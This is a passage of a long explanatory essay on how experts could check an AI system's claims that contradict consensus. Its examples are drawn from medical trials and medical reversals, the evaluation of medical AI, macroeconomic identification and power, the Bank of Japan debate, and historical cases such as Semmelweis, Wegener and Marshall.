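Individual doctors would hardly have noticed the extra deaths either. A doctor who gave the drugs to 20 such patients could expect one or two of them to die within ten months, compared with probably one or none without the drugs. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) puts survival after one year at 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo, so most patients on the drugs were still alive and could have credited their treatment. If the 755 patients on the drugs had died at the placebo group's rate, there would have been about 26 deaths instead of 63. The drugs probably caused the other 37 or so, but nobody can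 say which ones.

Pratt and Moye call the results "especially surprising" in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* because the patients' risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat had been only moderate. If an AI system had predicted the deaths in 1986, it would have contradicted common practice, and CAST would have proved it right within about three years. The trial could do this with only 89 deaths in this part because the effect was so large. Detecting a 10% change in the death rate would take about 2,800 deaths.

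### How often trials overturn standard practice

Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for other cases like CAST. They define a *medical reversal* as a practice that a randomised trial has found to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. They searched the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017, because an earlier survey had covered its previous ten years. They narrowed down the articles as follows:

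1. They found 3,017 articles that reported randomised trials of a medical practice.
2. They set aside 1,373 trials of new practices that doctors used only in research. This left 1,644 trials of established ones.
3. They set aside 1,229 trials in which the established practice did well or the result was unclear, which left 415.
4. They dropped 19 more because systematic reviews contradicted them, and ended up with 396 reversals.

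Two reviewers independently classified each article, and four physicians then checked the list. One reversal concerns thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots after a stroke. Clots were about as common with the stockings as without them, but 5% of patients who wore them had adverse events such as skin damage, compared with 1% of those who didn't. In another trial, people on a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kilograms with a wearable activity tracker and 5.9 kilograms without one.

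The 396 reversals amount to 24% of the trials of established practices. Researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of standard medicine is useless. The share also varies between fields. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices in cancer journals, or 13%. Even so, an AI system's claim that an established treatment doesn't help probably deserves a higher starting probability than the 5% in the earlier examples, at least if the treatment has never passed a good trial.

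Some of the 396 reversals may themselves be wrong, because a trial can miss a real benefit. One trial followed 160,921 women for an average of 10.7 years to test yearly mammograms from the age of about 40. The women offered screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a confidence interval from 34% fewer to 4% more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this as a reversal, although the interval includes a large benefit. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from the age of 40. Systematic reviews had confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

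Trials also tend to come late. Doctors had used compression stockings since the 1930s, but the trial in stroke patients appeared in 2009. They adopted pulmonary artery catheters, which measure pressures in and near the heart, in the 1970s, and a 2005 trial in patients with heart failure found no survival benefit. Herrera-Perez and colleagues add that even after such a trial, doctors give up the practice slowly and with resistance.

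Somebody also has to want the answer enough to fund a trial. Industry alone funded 9% of the reversal trials, although it funded between 35% and 49% of all trials registered from 2006 to 2014. A company has little to gain from testing a treatment that already sells, so if an AI system disputes an old, cheap treatment, its claim may go untested for decades.

### How researchers score medical AI

Most recent studies of medical AI compare its answers with known diagnoses or with doctors' opinions. Only a few measure whether patients do better.

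**Known diagnoses.** *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of them. The study, which *Science* published in April 2026, also compared a later version, o1, with two experienced doctors on the records of emergency patients in Boston. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that o1 correctly diagnosed about 67% of the 76 patients on arrival, compared with about 50–55% for the doctors.

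One of these patients had a blood clot in the lungs and was getting worse. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that the medical team suspected the medication wasn't working, while the AI suspected lupus, an autoimmune disease, and was right. The case is a good example of an AI disagreeing with experts in a way that can be checked.

*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) adds that the comparison took place in a controlled simulation.

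Tests of this kind need cases with a known diagnosis, so we learn little from them about illnesses that doctors never identify. A correct diagnosis also doesn't make the rest of the advice good. Peter Brodeur said in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might name the right disease but recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

Ordinary clinic visits often end without a definite diagnosis. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a system called AMIE on such visits. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists reviewed the patient's records, including laboratory results and scans, and chose the most reasonable diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. But those records contain results only for tests that somebody ordered. If AMIE had suggested a rare disease and nobody had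 tested for it, the internists would probably have counted it as wrong, even if the patient had the disease.

**Panels of doctors.** No test can show what the best treatment for a patient would have been, so researchers usually ask doctors. Brodeur and colleagues scored answers to five cases with a marking scheme that 25 experts helped develop. The median score was 86% for o1-preview and 34% for doctors using their usual reference works. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) relies on doctors even for diagnosis, scoring a model on real patients by how closely its diagnosis matches the doctors'. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) instead scores treatment plans against published recommendations. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes PrecepTron, an AI judge that imitates a panel and was developed and tested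 with 9,217 scores from eleven physicians.

Such scores can show that a model gives bad advice by current standards, but they can't show that its advice is better than the experts'. Suppose a panel is right about 90 out of 100 cases and an AI system is right about all 100. The system scores 90%, because the panel marks it wrong in the ten cases where the panel is mistaken. A system that copied the panel's answers, mistakes included, would score 100%. An AI judge that imitated the panel perfectly would give the same scores faster. In 1986 a panel of cardiologists would probably have marked a system down for advising against the drugs in CAST.

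*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found that doctors often disagreed with one another more than with the AI. It therefore proposes scoring a model relative to how much the experts disagree among themselves. This is fairer when doctors are divided, but it doesn't help a system that contradicts a unanimous panel.

**Patient outcomes.** Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had it. When GPT-4.1 did the reviewing, it found reductions of 19% and 22%. But when the clinics called patients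 later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested the tool in a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers again preferred the work of clinicians who had the tool, and the odds that they rated a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher for those clinicians. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not.

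The tool may still have helped, because the two groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, with an interval from a 45% cut to an 8% rise.

About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so one patient's recovery is almost no evidence that the AI's advice was good. The reviewers may have been right that care improved, if better care prevents only a few failures, or they may have rewarded thorough notes that make little difference to patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. By contrast, generating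 the advice cost about four US cents per patient, or less than $200 for everyone in the tool's half of the trial.

### Disagreements that doctors can settle quickly

Doctors can check some medical claims by examining a single patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician in Nairobi who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and suspected a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her notice something she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. Confirming it only required examining the child, so the specialist didn't have to trust the AI.

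Doctors can sometimes check a choice of treatment for one patient too. If someone who has almost stopped breathing after a heroin overdose starts to breathe normally within minutes of receiving the antidote naloxone, the antidote almost certainly worked. Nobody saw what would have happened without it, but the patient is very unlikely to have recovered so suddenly anyway.

With a long-lasting condition, a patient can try both options in turn. In a British trial called SAMSON, 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects took a statin for four months, a placebo for four months and nothing for four months, in random order. On average, their symptoms were almost as bad on the placebo as on the statin. After seeing their own results, half of them went back to taking statins. This method works only if the condition is stable and the treatment wears off, so Anna couldn't use it to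 test knee surgery, which can't be undone.

If an AI system recommends a different antibiotic from the doctor's, for some infections a laboratory can grow the patient's bacteria in a dish and test both drugs on them. A drug that works in the dish may still fail in the patient, for example because too little of it reaches the infected tissue. But if the bacteria keep growing in the doctor's antibiotic and die in the system's, then within a day or two the doctor has a good reason to switch.

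## Macroeconomics: few cases, no controls and a changing economy

A central bank has only one economy, so it can't try two interest rates at once, the way a laboratory can test two drugs on bacteria from the same patient. Suppose an AI system tells a central bank that cutting its interest rate from 4% to 2% would lower unemployment by one percentage point within two years without raising inflation. Most economists disagree, but the bank makes the cut. Two years later, unemployment is a point lower and inflation hasn't changed. The system may still have been wrong, because nobody knows what would have happened at 4%. Medical researchers would run a randomised trial to find out, but central banks don't set interest rates at random.

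### Why the next few years may not settle it

Central banks change interest rates because of what they expect to happen to the economy. Nakamura and Steinsson (2017), in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, give the example of 2008, when the US Federal Reserve cut rates sharply because house prices were collapsing and a recession was on its way. Output fell, and someone who knew only about that and the rate cuts might wrongly conclude that rate cuts cause recessions.

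A policy that works perfectly can even appear to have no effect. The economist Milton Friedman compared a good central bank to a thermostat. If a heating system always burns just enough fuel to keep a house at 20 degrees, fuel use will rise and fall while the temperature stays the same, so fuel will seem to have no effect on temperature.

*Identification* is economists' term for separating a policy's effects from the effects of whatever prompted it. A common method is to predict the interest rate from recent figures for output, inflation and a few other variables, and to treat any unpredicted change as if the Fed had made it at random. On 17 September 2001, six days after the terrorist attacks, the Fed cut its rate from 3.5% to 3%. The figures in these models didn't yet reflect the attacks, and Nakamura and Steinsson found that one such model recorded a random cut of 0.48 percentage points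 that month. An economist using the model would then wrongly attribute the weak economy after the attacks to the rate cut.

Other shocks can also coincide with a policy change. In 1936 and early 1937 the Fed announced that it would double the reserves banks had to hold. Industrial production then fell 33% between May 1937 and May 1938. Friedman and Anna Schwartz considered this strong evidence of the power of monetary policy. But the government had also sharply reduced its deficit in 1937, and Keynesian economists had long used the same recession as evidence of the power of government spending.

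People also change their behaviour when policy changes. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data may therefore disappear once a government tries to exploit it, which economists call the *Lucas critique*. Suppose that, in percentage points,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

In a hypothetical economy, people have expected 2% inflation for decades, and the actual rate varies around 2% by chance. Unemployment is usually 5%, but it is 4% in years with 4% inflation. An AI system trained on these data could describe the pattern correctly and advise the central bank to aim for 4% inflation. Unemployment would fall to 4% in the first year, and a bank that judged the advice then would think it had worked. But once workers and firms expected 4% inflation, they would allow for it when they agreed wages and set prices. Unemployment would return to 5%, and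 inflation would be two points higher than before.

### How many recessions a test would need

Suppose the system instead recommends a policy for recessions that would reduce the rise in unemployment by one percentage point. Economists can predict how far unemployment would rise without the policy, but their errors have a standard deviation of two points. The effect is therefore half a standard deviation. To detect it with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need

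n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 32 recessions.

The United States had 12 recessions from 1948 to 2020, or about one every six years, so observing 32 would take roughly two centuries. With 12, researchers would have about a 41% chance of detecting the effect.

This simplification favours the checker, because it assumes that the predictions are right on average, that recessions are independent of one another, and that the economy works the same way for two centuries. Without such predictions, researchers would have to compare recessions with and without the policy. They would need 63 of each, which would take more than seven centuries. But two recessions might be enough to test a very powerful policy that reduced the rise in unemployment by four points.

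Data from other countries add less information than the number of countries suggests, because recessions often hit many countries at once. If 20 countries tried the policy in the same global recession and their results had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as two independent cases. Researchers could remove the recession's shared effect by comparing countries that used the policy with countries that didn't. But governments choose policies partly in response to the state of their economies, so the two groups' results would probably have differed even without the policy.

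### What natural experiments can show

Economists therefore look for *natural experiments*, events that changed policy for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. Nakamura and Steinsson asked prominent macroeconomists for the most convincing evidence that monetary policy affects more than the general level of prices. One of the most common answers was the end of fixed exchange rates in 1973.

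Until then, the United States and West Germany had kept their exchange rate nearly fixed under an international agreement, the Bretton Woods system. The *real exchange rate* compares what the same goods cost in two countries. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100 in America and 300 marks in Germany, and a dollar buys 3 marks. The two baskets cost the same. If the dollar falls to 2.85 marks and shops don't change their prices, the German basket costs an American about $105.

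The standard deviation of monthly changes in the real exchange rate was more than four times as high in the two years after the dollar began to float in February 1973 as in the two years before. If monetary policy had no real effects, floating the dollar would not have changed how the real exchange rate behaved. The imbalances that brought down Bretton Woods had built up over several years, so it is hard to think of anything else that changed so suddenly that month.

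Newer work has strengthened this finding but cast doubt on the usual explanation for it. In *The Mussa Puzzle*, Petracchi (2021) studied 31 European countries from 1954 to 2019 and found that whenever a new monetary regime changed the volatility of the ordinary exchange rate, the volatility of the real exchange rate changed too. Many economists had concluded from the events of 1973 that firms are slow to adjust their prices. In *Mussa Puzzle Redux*, Itskhoki and Mukhin (2025) argue that the data don't support this, because the behaviour of other macroeconomic variables didn't change at the same time. In slides from 2019, they proposed that monetary policy works through risk premia, the extra returns investors demand for taking risks.

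The 1973 experiment doesn't show whether a central bank should choose 4% or 2%. Evidence on what happens after ordinary interest rate decisions would help. Nakamura and Steinsson measured how market interest rates moved in the 30 minutes around Fed announcements. Little other news arrives in half an hour, so the announcement almost certainly caused most of the movement. But these movements are small, and many other things affect output over the following months, so the method has little power to detect an effect on output.

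Growth forecasts also rose after surprise rate increases, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. Nakamura and Steinsson think forecasters took an increase as a sign that the Fed was optimistic about the economy. In 2023 Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson proposed instead that the Fed and the forecasters were responding to the same earlier news.

Estimates of how much a rate change affects the economy vary widely with the method used. Christina and David Romer removed the part of each rate change that the Fed's own forecasts could explain. Their estimates of the peak effects on industrial production and unemployment were about six times as large as those from standard models. An AI system could disagree with most economists about the effect of a rate cut and still find a published estimate to support its claim.

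### Government spending

Economists have also spent decades estimating the *government spending multiplier*, the increase in output for each extra dollar the government spends. Ramey (2019) reviews this research in *Ten Years after the Financial Crisis* and finds that most estimates of the average multiplier lie between 0.6 and 1. For tax changes the range is −2 to −3, so a tax cut of $100 billion would raise output by $200 billion to $300 billion. Ramey also identifies circumstances in which the multipliers fall outside these ranges.

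Suppose an AI system claims that the spending multiplier is 1.8 in a deep recession when interest rates are near zero. Ramey's range doesn't refute this, because it describes averages, and there have been few such recessions to study.

Even the average multiplier is hard to estimate. Robert Barro and Charles Redlick estimated it at 0.6 to 0.7 using military spending, because the United States entered the world wars for reasons other than a recession. But Nakamura and Steinsson point out that nearly all the information comes from those two wars and, to a lesser extent, the Korean War. With later data alone, the confidence interval includes every remotely plausible value. Wartime patriotism may have made people work more, which would make the multiplier look too large, while wartime controls such as rationing would make it look too small. Barro and Redlick think patriotism mattered more, but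 Robert Hall thinks the controls did.

Comparing regions provides more data. When the United States built up its military after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, military spending rose much more in California than in Illinois, because arms factories are unevenly spread. Using several such build-ups, Nakamura and Steinsson estimated that when military spending rises by a dollar more in one state than in others, output there rises by about $1.50 more.

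The comparison cancels out anything that affects all states equally, such as a rise in interest rates or federal taxes, so its result isn't the national multiplier. Nakamura and Steinsson instead use the result to test economic models. Two standard textbook models predict a much smaller regional effect, so the evidence counts against them. A model that does fit can imply a large national multiplier when interest rates are stuck at zero. That would support the AI system's claim, but only as far as one trusts the model.

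### A spreadsheet error and an open question

Parts of an economic argument can be easy to check even when its conclusion isn't. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with government debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War, while those with less debt had grown by about 3 to 4%. Politicians in Europe and America cited the study in support of spending cuts.

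In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student in Massachusetts, obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five of the 20 countries. With Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, he also criticised the study for omitting some years of data and for giving one bad year in New Zealand as much weight as 19 years in Britain. After they changed all three, average growth above the 90% line was 2.2%. The spreadsheet error accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of the difference.

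Reinhart and Rogoff quickly admitted the spreadsheet error, which anyone could confirm by looking at the formula, but they defended their weighting. It remained unclear whether high debt slows growth. Even in the corrected figures, countries with debt above 90% of GDP grew about a percentage point more slowly than those with debt between 60% and 90%. But slow growth also raises the debt ratio. If a country has debt of 85 and GDP of 100, a 6% fall in GDP takes the ratio past 90% without any new borrowing.

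If an AI system had found the faulty formula in 2010, it could have proved within minutes that a prominent study contained a mistake, but this would not have shown that high debt is harmless.

### Inflation forecasts that failed on both sides

In March 2021 the median Fed official forecast that US prices would rise by 2.4% that year. They rose by more than 5%. Many economists had expected any increase in inflation to be small and brief. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, had warned in February that the government's spending plans might cause inflation of a kind Americans hadn't seen in a generation.

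Consumer price inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. Summers, who had been right about the rise, said that month that bringing inflation under control would take five years of unemployment above 5%, or a shorter period of higher unemployment. He was wrong about this. A year later inflation was 3%, and unemployment stayed below 4% throughout 2023.

These failures didn't settle what had caused the inflation. Economists who blamed supply problems could say that inflation fell because supply chains recovered and energy became cheaper. Those who blamed excessive demand could credit the Fed, which raised its interest rate from near zero to above 5% between March 2022 and July 2023. These changes happened at about the same time, so the fall in inflation is compatible with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

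A forecast also depends on events that the theory behind it doesn't cover. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed up food and energy prices, and a forecaster who had underestimated inflation could reasonably blame the war for part of the error. A weather forecaster can also explain away an error, but their next forecast can be checked a day later.

### Yudkowsky and the Bank of Japan

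Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and is not an economist, disagreed with the Bank of Japan after reading economics blogs. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he claims that the bank was creating too little money and that this cost Japan trillions of dollars. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this, since Japan's ageing population or heavy regulation might also explain its slow growth.

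Less than a month later, the bank, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky writes that Japan's real output, which had been on a falling trend, then grew by 2.3%, and concludes that a lack of money had been holding the economy back.

Yudkowsky was wrong about Japan's real output, and this part of the dispute was easy to check. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, compared his account with official statistics. Output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2% in 2013, and Barnett saw no significant change in the trend afterwards.

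One year's growth would have been weak evidence anyway. Suppose annual growth under the old policy would have averaged 1%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the new policy would add one point if it worked. Growth of 2% would then be only 1.13 times as likely if the policy worked as if it did nothing. That would raise a 50% probability that the policy worked to 53%.

Other things changed too. In *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, a speech he gave as governor of the bank, Ueda (2024) says that the policy helped Japan out of deflation together with government spending and tax policy and a recovery abroad. The bank had hoped to reach 2% inflation in about two years, but *BOJ Bulldozes Massive Easing despite Little Yield in Late 2015* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that it had made little progress by late 2015, partly because energy prices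 had fallen. The inflation figures alone don't show whether the bank still created too little money, as supporters of the policy can say, or whether creating money didn't work as promised, as sceptics can say.

There is a better case for Yudkowsky's view than the one he made. *Estimating Effects of Expansionary Monetary Policy* (2021), by Kawamoto, Nakazawa and colleagues at the bank, uses a model of the economy to simulate Japan without the new policy. The Japan Times (2024) reports that a later staff study estimated that the policy raised the level of GDP by up to 1.8%, on average, from April 2013 to early 2024. The journalist Kihara gives a range of 1.3% to 1.8% from the bank's review. Japan's annual output is roughly $5 trillion, so the gain would total $0.7 trillion to $1 trillion over eleven years. That is less than the trillions Yudkowsky had in mind, but an earlier or more forceful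 policy might have achieved more. The policy could also have helped even though the trend did not change, because Japan's working-age population was shrinking and growth might otherwise have slowed.

But these estimates depend on economic models, since nobody could observe a Japan without the policy. They also come from the bank that carried out the policy. The Japan Times notes that the bank's studies have generally favoured its past policies, and Arab News' *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024) reports criticism that the review hadn't adequately analysed the side effects. Ueda himself calls the effects uncertain. The new policy probably helped somewhat, but the events after 2013 didn't show that the old one had cost trillions.

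Yudkowsky calls the example cherry-picked. He also raises the objection that governments are most likely to try a critic's most respectable ideas, and notes that Nobel laureates had already criticised the bank. He was contradicting the people in charge, not most economists, so even a clear success would be weak evidence of how often an outsider is right against a whole profession.

His wider argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on what happened in 2013. The bank's governors earned no bonus if Japan grew faster, and no outsider could make money by correcting their mistake, whereas anyone who spots an error in the stock market can profit from it. This difference is a good reason to start with more confidence in a critic of a central bank than in a critic of stock prices, but it doesn't show that the central bank's critic is right.

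### Testing an AI system on past data

A central bank might try to avoid the long wait by testing an AI system on history. It could, for example, ask the system to predict inflation after 2010 and compare the answer with the official figures. But the system may have read those figures in training. In 2025 Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that language models could recall the exact values of important economic statistics from before their training data ended. Telling the models to ignore what happened after a given date didn't prevent this.

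The bank could also ask for a new inflation forecast every month, which would give it 36 results in three years. Good results would be a reason to trust the system's next forecast, as long as policy stayed the same, but a much weaker reason to trust its advice on changing policy. In the earlier example, a system that had learned to expect 4% unemployment whenever inflation was 4% would have forecast unemployment correctly for decades, until the bank took its advice.

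## Is checkable dissent the only kind that gets accepted?

An AI system could be right about a diet or an interest rate without anyone being able to confirm it, and experts might then go on believing the opposite. This suggests that experts who reject an AI system's conclusion will come to accept it only after it passes a check they trust. The claim would still hold if experts ignored a good check, but it would be false if they came to accept a conclusion they had rejected without any check having been done.

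Experts, institutions and the public may also accept the same conclusion at different times. Experts accept a conclusion when most of them rely on it in their own work, and institutions accept a conclusion when they change their rules or spend money because of it. Mathematicians had accepted Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture by about 2006, but the Clay Institute didn't award its Millennium Prize for it until 2010. The US government recommended full-fat dairy in January 2026 while nutrition researchers were still arguing about it.

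### Why a check seems necessary

People outside a field can't judge an AI system's reasoning, and the experts' agreement makes a claim that contradicts them unlikely to be true. If 5% of such claims are true, the odds against any one of them are 19 to 1. To raise its probability to 50%, a person needs evidence that is 19 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false.

A convincing explanation is rarely such strong evidence. If explanations of true claims convince 60% of readers and explanations of false ones convince 40%, being convinced should raise the probability that a claim is true only from 5% to 7%. In the earlier example, a check with a 1% false-accept rate raised it to 83%.

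This argument is about what people should believe, which may differ from what they do believe. It also leaves out track records, which can make a system's next claim credible before anyone tests it. But someone had to check the earlier claims, so the general claim should be broadened to include checks on enough similar claims.

### One right person in a group

Psychologists have studied a small version of this problem, in which one member of a group has the right answer and the others don't. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other?

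The right answer is A and 7, though many people choose A and 4. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. *Due deference to denialism* reports that about 10% of people solve such puzzles alone, but about 70% of answers are right when groups can exchange reasons. A random group of six has only a 47% chance of including someone who can solve the puzzle alone, so discussion must do more than spread answers that a member already had.

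The puzzle has high *demonstrability*, meaning that someone with the right answer can use shared standards to show the others that it is right. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for this in 1986, which Levine and Smith (2013) describe in *Group Cognition*. The table applies them to Rybin's delivery network and to the claim that giving up dairy cuts the death rate by 10%.

| Condition | Delivery network | Giving up dairy |
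|---|---|---|
| The group agrees on a system for finding the answer | Everyone accepts arithmetic | Researchers disagree about how far to trust cohort studies |
| There is enough information to reach the answer | The map lists every road, order and toll | No large enough trial exists |
| Members without the answer can recognise it | A reader can add up the loads | Specialists can read the same data and disagree |
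| Someone who has the answer is able and willing to demonstrate it | The system can print the network | The system can explain its reasons but can't supply the missing trial |

When the right answer is obvious once somebody explains it, as in algebra, one correct member is usually enough to win over the group. With vocabulary, analogies and general knowledge, it usually takes two. On matters of judgement, such as a jury's verdict, the larger faction tends to win. *The more the merrier?* points out that when an answer is hard to prove correct, a group can miss a correct solution that one of its members has already proposed.

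Levine and Smith give several reasons why larger factions win. Larger factions have more arguments and speaking time, and they can reward or punish others socially. People in a minority also start to doubt themselves, and siding with the majority is the quickest way to reach agreement. An AI system that contradicts a profession is in a minority of one, but it can produce as many arguments as a large faction.

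One of Laughlin's tasks combines both kinds of decision. The experimenter thinks of a rule about playing cards and shows a card that fits it, such as the four of diamonds. The group proposes a rule, plays a card to test it, and learns whether that card fits the experimenter's rule. Anyone can check whether "diamonds" or "fours" is consistent with the cards so far. When several rules are consistent, groups tend to test the one with the most supporters. They still usually settle on the right rule, because no later card can refute it. Economists whose theories all fit the same 12 recessions are in a similar position, but they have to wait about six years for another recession to test their theories.

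Arguments can persuade people of a right answer without any show of confidence. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave individuals written arguments against their own answers, with nothing to show how confident the writer was, and many switched to the right answer. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only see one another's answers.

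Hugo Mercier explains such results by distinguishing between producing arguments and evaluating them. He expects groups to reason better when their members disagree, because they then do more evaluating. This is encouraging for AI dissent, but the people in these experiments had held their wrong answers for only a few minutes, and an expert who has built a career on a belief has more to lose. The puzzles also had answers that an argument could prove. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* makes the same qualification, attributing the success of a lone correct member to shared concepts that let people settle whether an answer is right.

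### Semmelweis, Wegener and Marshall

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one where medical students trained and one where midwives did, which admitted women on alternate days. In 1846, 11.4% of the mothers in the students' clinic died, compared with 2.8% in the midwives' clinic. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor there, concluded that students and doctors were carrying something on their hands from the dissecting room, and in May 1847 he made them wash in a chlorine solution. In 1848, 45 of the 3,556 mothers in the students' clinic died, when about 400 would have died at the 1846 rate. The clinic's death rate had fallen to 1.3%, the same as in the midwives' clinic.

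Few outsiders today would find Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence hard to understand, yet most leading obstetricians still rejected his explanation of childbed fever when he died in 1865. Doctors widely adopted antiseptic methods only after Joseph Lister published his surgical results in 1867 and researchers identified the bacteria that cause such infections.

Semmelweis's figures met some of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions better than others. Many doctors didn't agree that comparing death rates could establish a cause, and the rates had risen and fallen before for no known reason. Semmelweis also left the first reports to his friends and didn't publish his full account until about 13 years after his discovery. Some readers thought he was blaming only corpses, but he had come to believe that decaying matter from living patients could cause the fever too. Doctors who accepted his explanation had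 to admit that doctors had killed their own patients.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists, especially in America, were unconvinced, partly because the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. As a direct check, he also offered old measurements of Greenland's position, which implied that it was moving more than ten metres a year. The true figure is about two centimetres, so the critics were right to distrust that check.

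Better evidence for continental drift came in the 1960s. Molten rock rises along ridges in the ocean floor and records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. The field has reversed many times, at dates that geologists knew from lava on land. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if the ocean floor was spreading, there should be magnetic stripes on both sides of a ridge, with widths that matched those dates. In 1966 a survey of a ridge in the South Pacific found stripes that were almost perfect mirror images of each other. Most earth scientists accepted continental drift within a few years, long before anyone measured the continents' movement directly in the 1980s. However, some geologists had accepted it decades earlier, among them Alexander du Toit in South Africa, who was impressed by how well the rocks there matched those in South America.

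In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, proposed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* causes most stomach ulcers. Doctors generally blamed excess acid and stress, and many thought bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, and his stomach became inflamed within days. This showed the bacteria could cause inflammation, but he didn't get an ulcer.

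Trials of antibiotics provided stronger evidence. In an Austrian trial of 104 patients, published in 1993, ulcers came back within a year in 8% of patients who had received antibiotics and 86% of those who hadn't. In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. The public took longer to accept that infection could cause ulcers. In a 1997 American survey, only about a quarter of people knew this, and most blamed stress.

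Most experts accepted the dissenting views on continental drift and ulcers within a few years of a convincing check, as the claim predicts. Semmelweis's case shows that a check may not be enough, particularly when experts don't agree on what counts as one. Du Toit is a partial exception, because he accepted drift on evidence that most of his colleagues found too weak. Checks can also end a dispute by refuting the dissenter. When two chemists announced in March 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, other laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and within about two months most physicists had dismissed the result.

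### How people respond to AI advice

Experiments on AI advice can test the claim more directly, though most concern advice about a single case rather than a belief shared by a whole profession. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments in which an AI recommended an answer, usually with an explanation, and a person made the final decision. Fok and Weld wanted to know when people with AI advice do better than either the people or the AI alone, and argued that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

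Their table lists 29 results. In 24 of these, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. For example, it might list the factors behind a prediction that a defendant would reoffend. People given such explanations outperformed both the AI alone and people alone in only three of the 24, and in those three, people using the AI without explanations did too. In the other five results, the explanation let people verify the answer, for example by showing a path through a maze or a passage that answered a trivia question. In all five, people using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone.

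Five successes don't prove the rule, because Fok and Weld classified the experiments themselves, and mazes differ from court cases in more than how easily an answer can be checked. But Fok and Weld also explain why the rule should hold. Someone who classifies images correctly 80% of the time can gain from an AI that is right only 10% of the time if they can recognise its right answers. They accept those and classify the rest themselves, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

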